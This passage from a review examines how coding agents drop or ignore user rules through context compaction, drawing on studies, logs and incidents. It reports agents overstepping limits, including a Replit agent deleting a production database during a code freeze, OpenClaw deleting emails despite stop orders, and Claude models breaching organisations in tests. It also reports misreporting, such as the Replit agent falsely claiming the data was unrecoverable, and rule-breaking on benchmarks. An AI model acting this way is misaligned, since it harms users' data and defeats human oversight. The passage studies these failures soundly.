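Across the three models, summaries omitted an average of 0.92 rules at the first compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 compacted much more often than Claude and so produced more of the late summaries, which probably explains part of the rise.

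Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rules best. When it did break one, it was usually within the first 30 or so steps of a run of about 1,400, before any compaction, so compaction can't have caused those violations. The paper's main text says that cheating began before the first compaction, but its appendix shows this only for Claude. The two OpenAI models mostly broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. This is weak evidence that dropping the rule caused the violation, because their summaries dropped most rules nearly every time. In runs with no violation before the first compaction, agents went on to break a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it, counting each rule after each compaction as one case. This difference could be due to chance.

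Salle and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are "compaction-friendly" because the goal stays fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent can recover its progress from the disk. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the harness compacted the context at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000. With early compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on reproducing research papers, but it did no worse on ProgramBench.

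Saving the full history to a file before each compaction didn't raise scores on any benchmark. This fits the earlier point that an archive helps only if something prompts the agent to open it.

Agents can also break rules without lowering their ordinary benchmark scores, so a stable score is not evidence that they followed the rules. When the researchers gave zero to every run with a violation, scores fell as the number of compactions rose, while the ordinary scores stayed level. This decline is weak evidence that compaction causes violations, because each model had at most three violations at any level of compaction, and runs with more compactions are longer, which leaves more time for a violation.

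### What developers object to

A larger set of logs shows how often lost context appears to cause complaints. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including some from SWE-chat. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and 16,118 remained after a second check removed poorly supported claims.

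The agent violated an explicit instruction in 38% of cases. The share was 49% for command-line agents and 32% for agents inside a code editor. Command-line agents tend to get broader tasks, but they also differ in model and users, so the interface may not explain the gap.

Context loss, meaning that the agent failed to carry earlier decisions or constraints forward, was the identified cause of only 4.3% of the episodes. In 36%, the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and in 27% the cause couldn't be identified from the log. The 4.3% is probably too low for long sessions, because the typical session in the data had only three to five user messages and few would have reached compaction. The causes were assigned by a model whose labels matched those of human experts 72% of the time, and some rules lost in a summary could have been labeled as rules the agent ignored.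 Even so, the low figure fits Salle and colleagues' finding that most violations involved constraints still in the summary.

In most episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to undo, such as work committed to the wrong branch, which is similar to the mistake that the developer in the invoice example wants to prevent. Another 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to undo. In one, an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted unsaved work.

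Tang and colleagues stress that 91% of the visible fixes came only after the developer objected. This is partly true by definition, because they count an episode only if the developer objected. They would usually miss mistakes that an agent corrected before anyone complained, and mistakes that the developer fixed by hand without objecting.

Problems also tended to recur from one session to the next. After a session with an episode, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session with none. Some projects are harder and some developers complain more, so this is weak evidence that problems in one session lead to problems in the next.

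From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share of episodes involving violated instructions grew. That share could have grown without violations becoming more common if coding errors declined faster. One reason may be that developers find it easier to train models to write code that passes tests than to follow a user's preferences.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers define a complaint. Tang and colleagues counted episodes, which can span several messages, and found about one for every 20 user messages in command-line sessions. Baumann and colleagues classed nearly half of the messages in SWE-chat as pushback, a category that includes any correction or report of a failure.

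Both datasets come from people who chose to publish their work with agents, and may omit sessions that users gave up on. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success rating of 73 out of 100 would be 59 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

### How approval and interruption change with experience

When a summary or an agent drops a rule, the developer can still catch the mistake by approving each action in advance or by watching and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined which method Claude Code users rely on. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent next stops.

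Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the most experienced users are an unusual group. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so a user with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who had a bad early experience may have stopped using the product. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more corrections even if users supervised no more closely than before.

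Monitoring works only if the user notices the problem in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A developer would struggle to watch every command for that long, and a single command can push to the main branch. The trial with paid testers showed that approving each action is not a reliable safeguard either. Auto mode has since become the default in Claude Code, so the figures from early 2026 may not describe how people supervise it now.

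An agent can reduce the need for interruptions by asking when an instruction is unclear. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in SWE-chat, where Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two groups of users differ, and Anthropic may count more kinds of stops, since its list of stops includes requests for passwords and test results.

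Changes of plan seem fairly uncommon in both sources. Changed requirements accounted for 5% of interruptions in Anthropic's sample. Baumann and colleagues classed users as "mind changers" in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of other sessions. Each session received only one label, so someone who mostly corrected details and changed the goal once might not be counted as a mind changer. Neither figure includes returns to an unfinished task, so the logs don't show how often developers create the situation that Switch-SWE tests.

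### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

Two well-known incidents involved agents that deleted data against a user's instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which holds live data.

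The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered it manually, but Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback function had worked.

The cause is much less certain. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without a record of what led to it, so this reply is weak evidence of the cause. The published accounts don't establish whether the instruction about the freeze was still in the agent's context, or whether a change of task played any part.

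The agent's access is a better-supported explanation. Masad said that an agent working in development had reached production data, and Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved its rollback system and built a mode in which the agent can plan but not change live code. With the databases separated, an agent that forgets or ignores a code freeze should no longer be able to delete live data.

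Setup errors can cause harm in tests too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

The second incident, in early 2026, inspired Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an assistant called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete or archive and told it "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot that the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog shows that she told it three times within about two minutes to stop, while it kept running commands to clear out old emails.

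It is unclear how much damage the agent did. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds of emails were lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails.

Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction when the harness compacted its context. The same request had worked in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The controlled experiment later showed that compaction can cause this kind of loss, but it didn't establish that it did in her case. She had also tried to remove every instruction to be proactive, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out yet.

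Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored Yue's orders to stop, because she gave them after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held her messages back until the current run of commands was over, or the model may have received them and carried on. These problems need different fixes, though a stop button that halts the program would work in either case. Better summaries wouldn't help with either problem. According to the OECD's summary, Yue finally had to intervene physically.

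Incidents like these two can show that a failure is possible and which safeguards were missing, but they can't show how common it is or that it becomes more common when an agent changes tasks. Nobody knows how many agents have worked through a code freeze or a large inbox without deleting anything, and these two incidents became widely known partly because the users posted about them.

### How organisations restrict their agents

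Many organisations don't give agents long, open-ended work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot phase, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. The study ran from April to November 2025.

Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation, and 74% of them said that people evaluate their agent's output. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used a fixed workflow. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but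 can't change the order.

Teams also limit what their agents can access. One agent that investigates faults in live systems can read data and write a report but can't change anything. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated copy first, or give the agent only the permissions of the employee it works for. Only one interviewed team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

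These restrictions limit the failures that context switches can cause. An agent that stops after ten steps rarely fills its context window, and a fixed workflow determines which task comes next. The person who intervenes can restate a rule that no longer appears in the context. But the survey doesn't measure how much any restriction improves reliability, because the teams didn't run the same agent with and without it.

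Changing the model can still disrupt such a system. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that their prompts and tests depend on how a particular model behaves, so a newer model can break a workflow that used to work. A newer model may cause this problem even if it does better on benchmarks. One team therefore kept old models running alongside new ones.

Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models also suggest widespread supervision. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person. These figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and tended to overcount human involvement. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex.

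Pan and colleagues' respondents describe systems that reached users. If most abandoned agents also stopped after ten steps, the limit would explain little of why these systems succeeded. Experimental agents in the same survey took more steps, perhaps because teams tighten the limits before release or because they seldom release agents with loose limits. Many respondents also came from the researchers' professional networks.

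The survey is a poor guide to coding assistants like the one in the invoice example. Coding agents can check more of their own work than an agent that prepares insurance requests, because they can run the code and its tests. Developers therefore have more reason to let them work longer, and the harness is more likely to drop an instruction from the context during a longer session.
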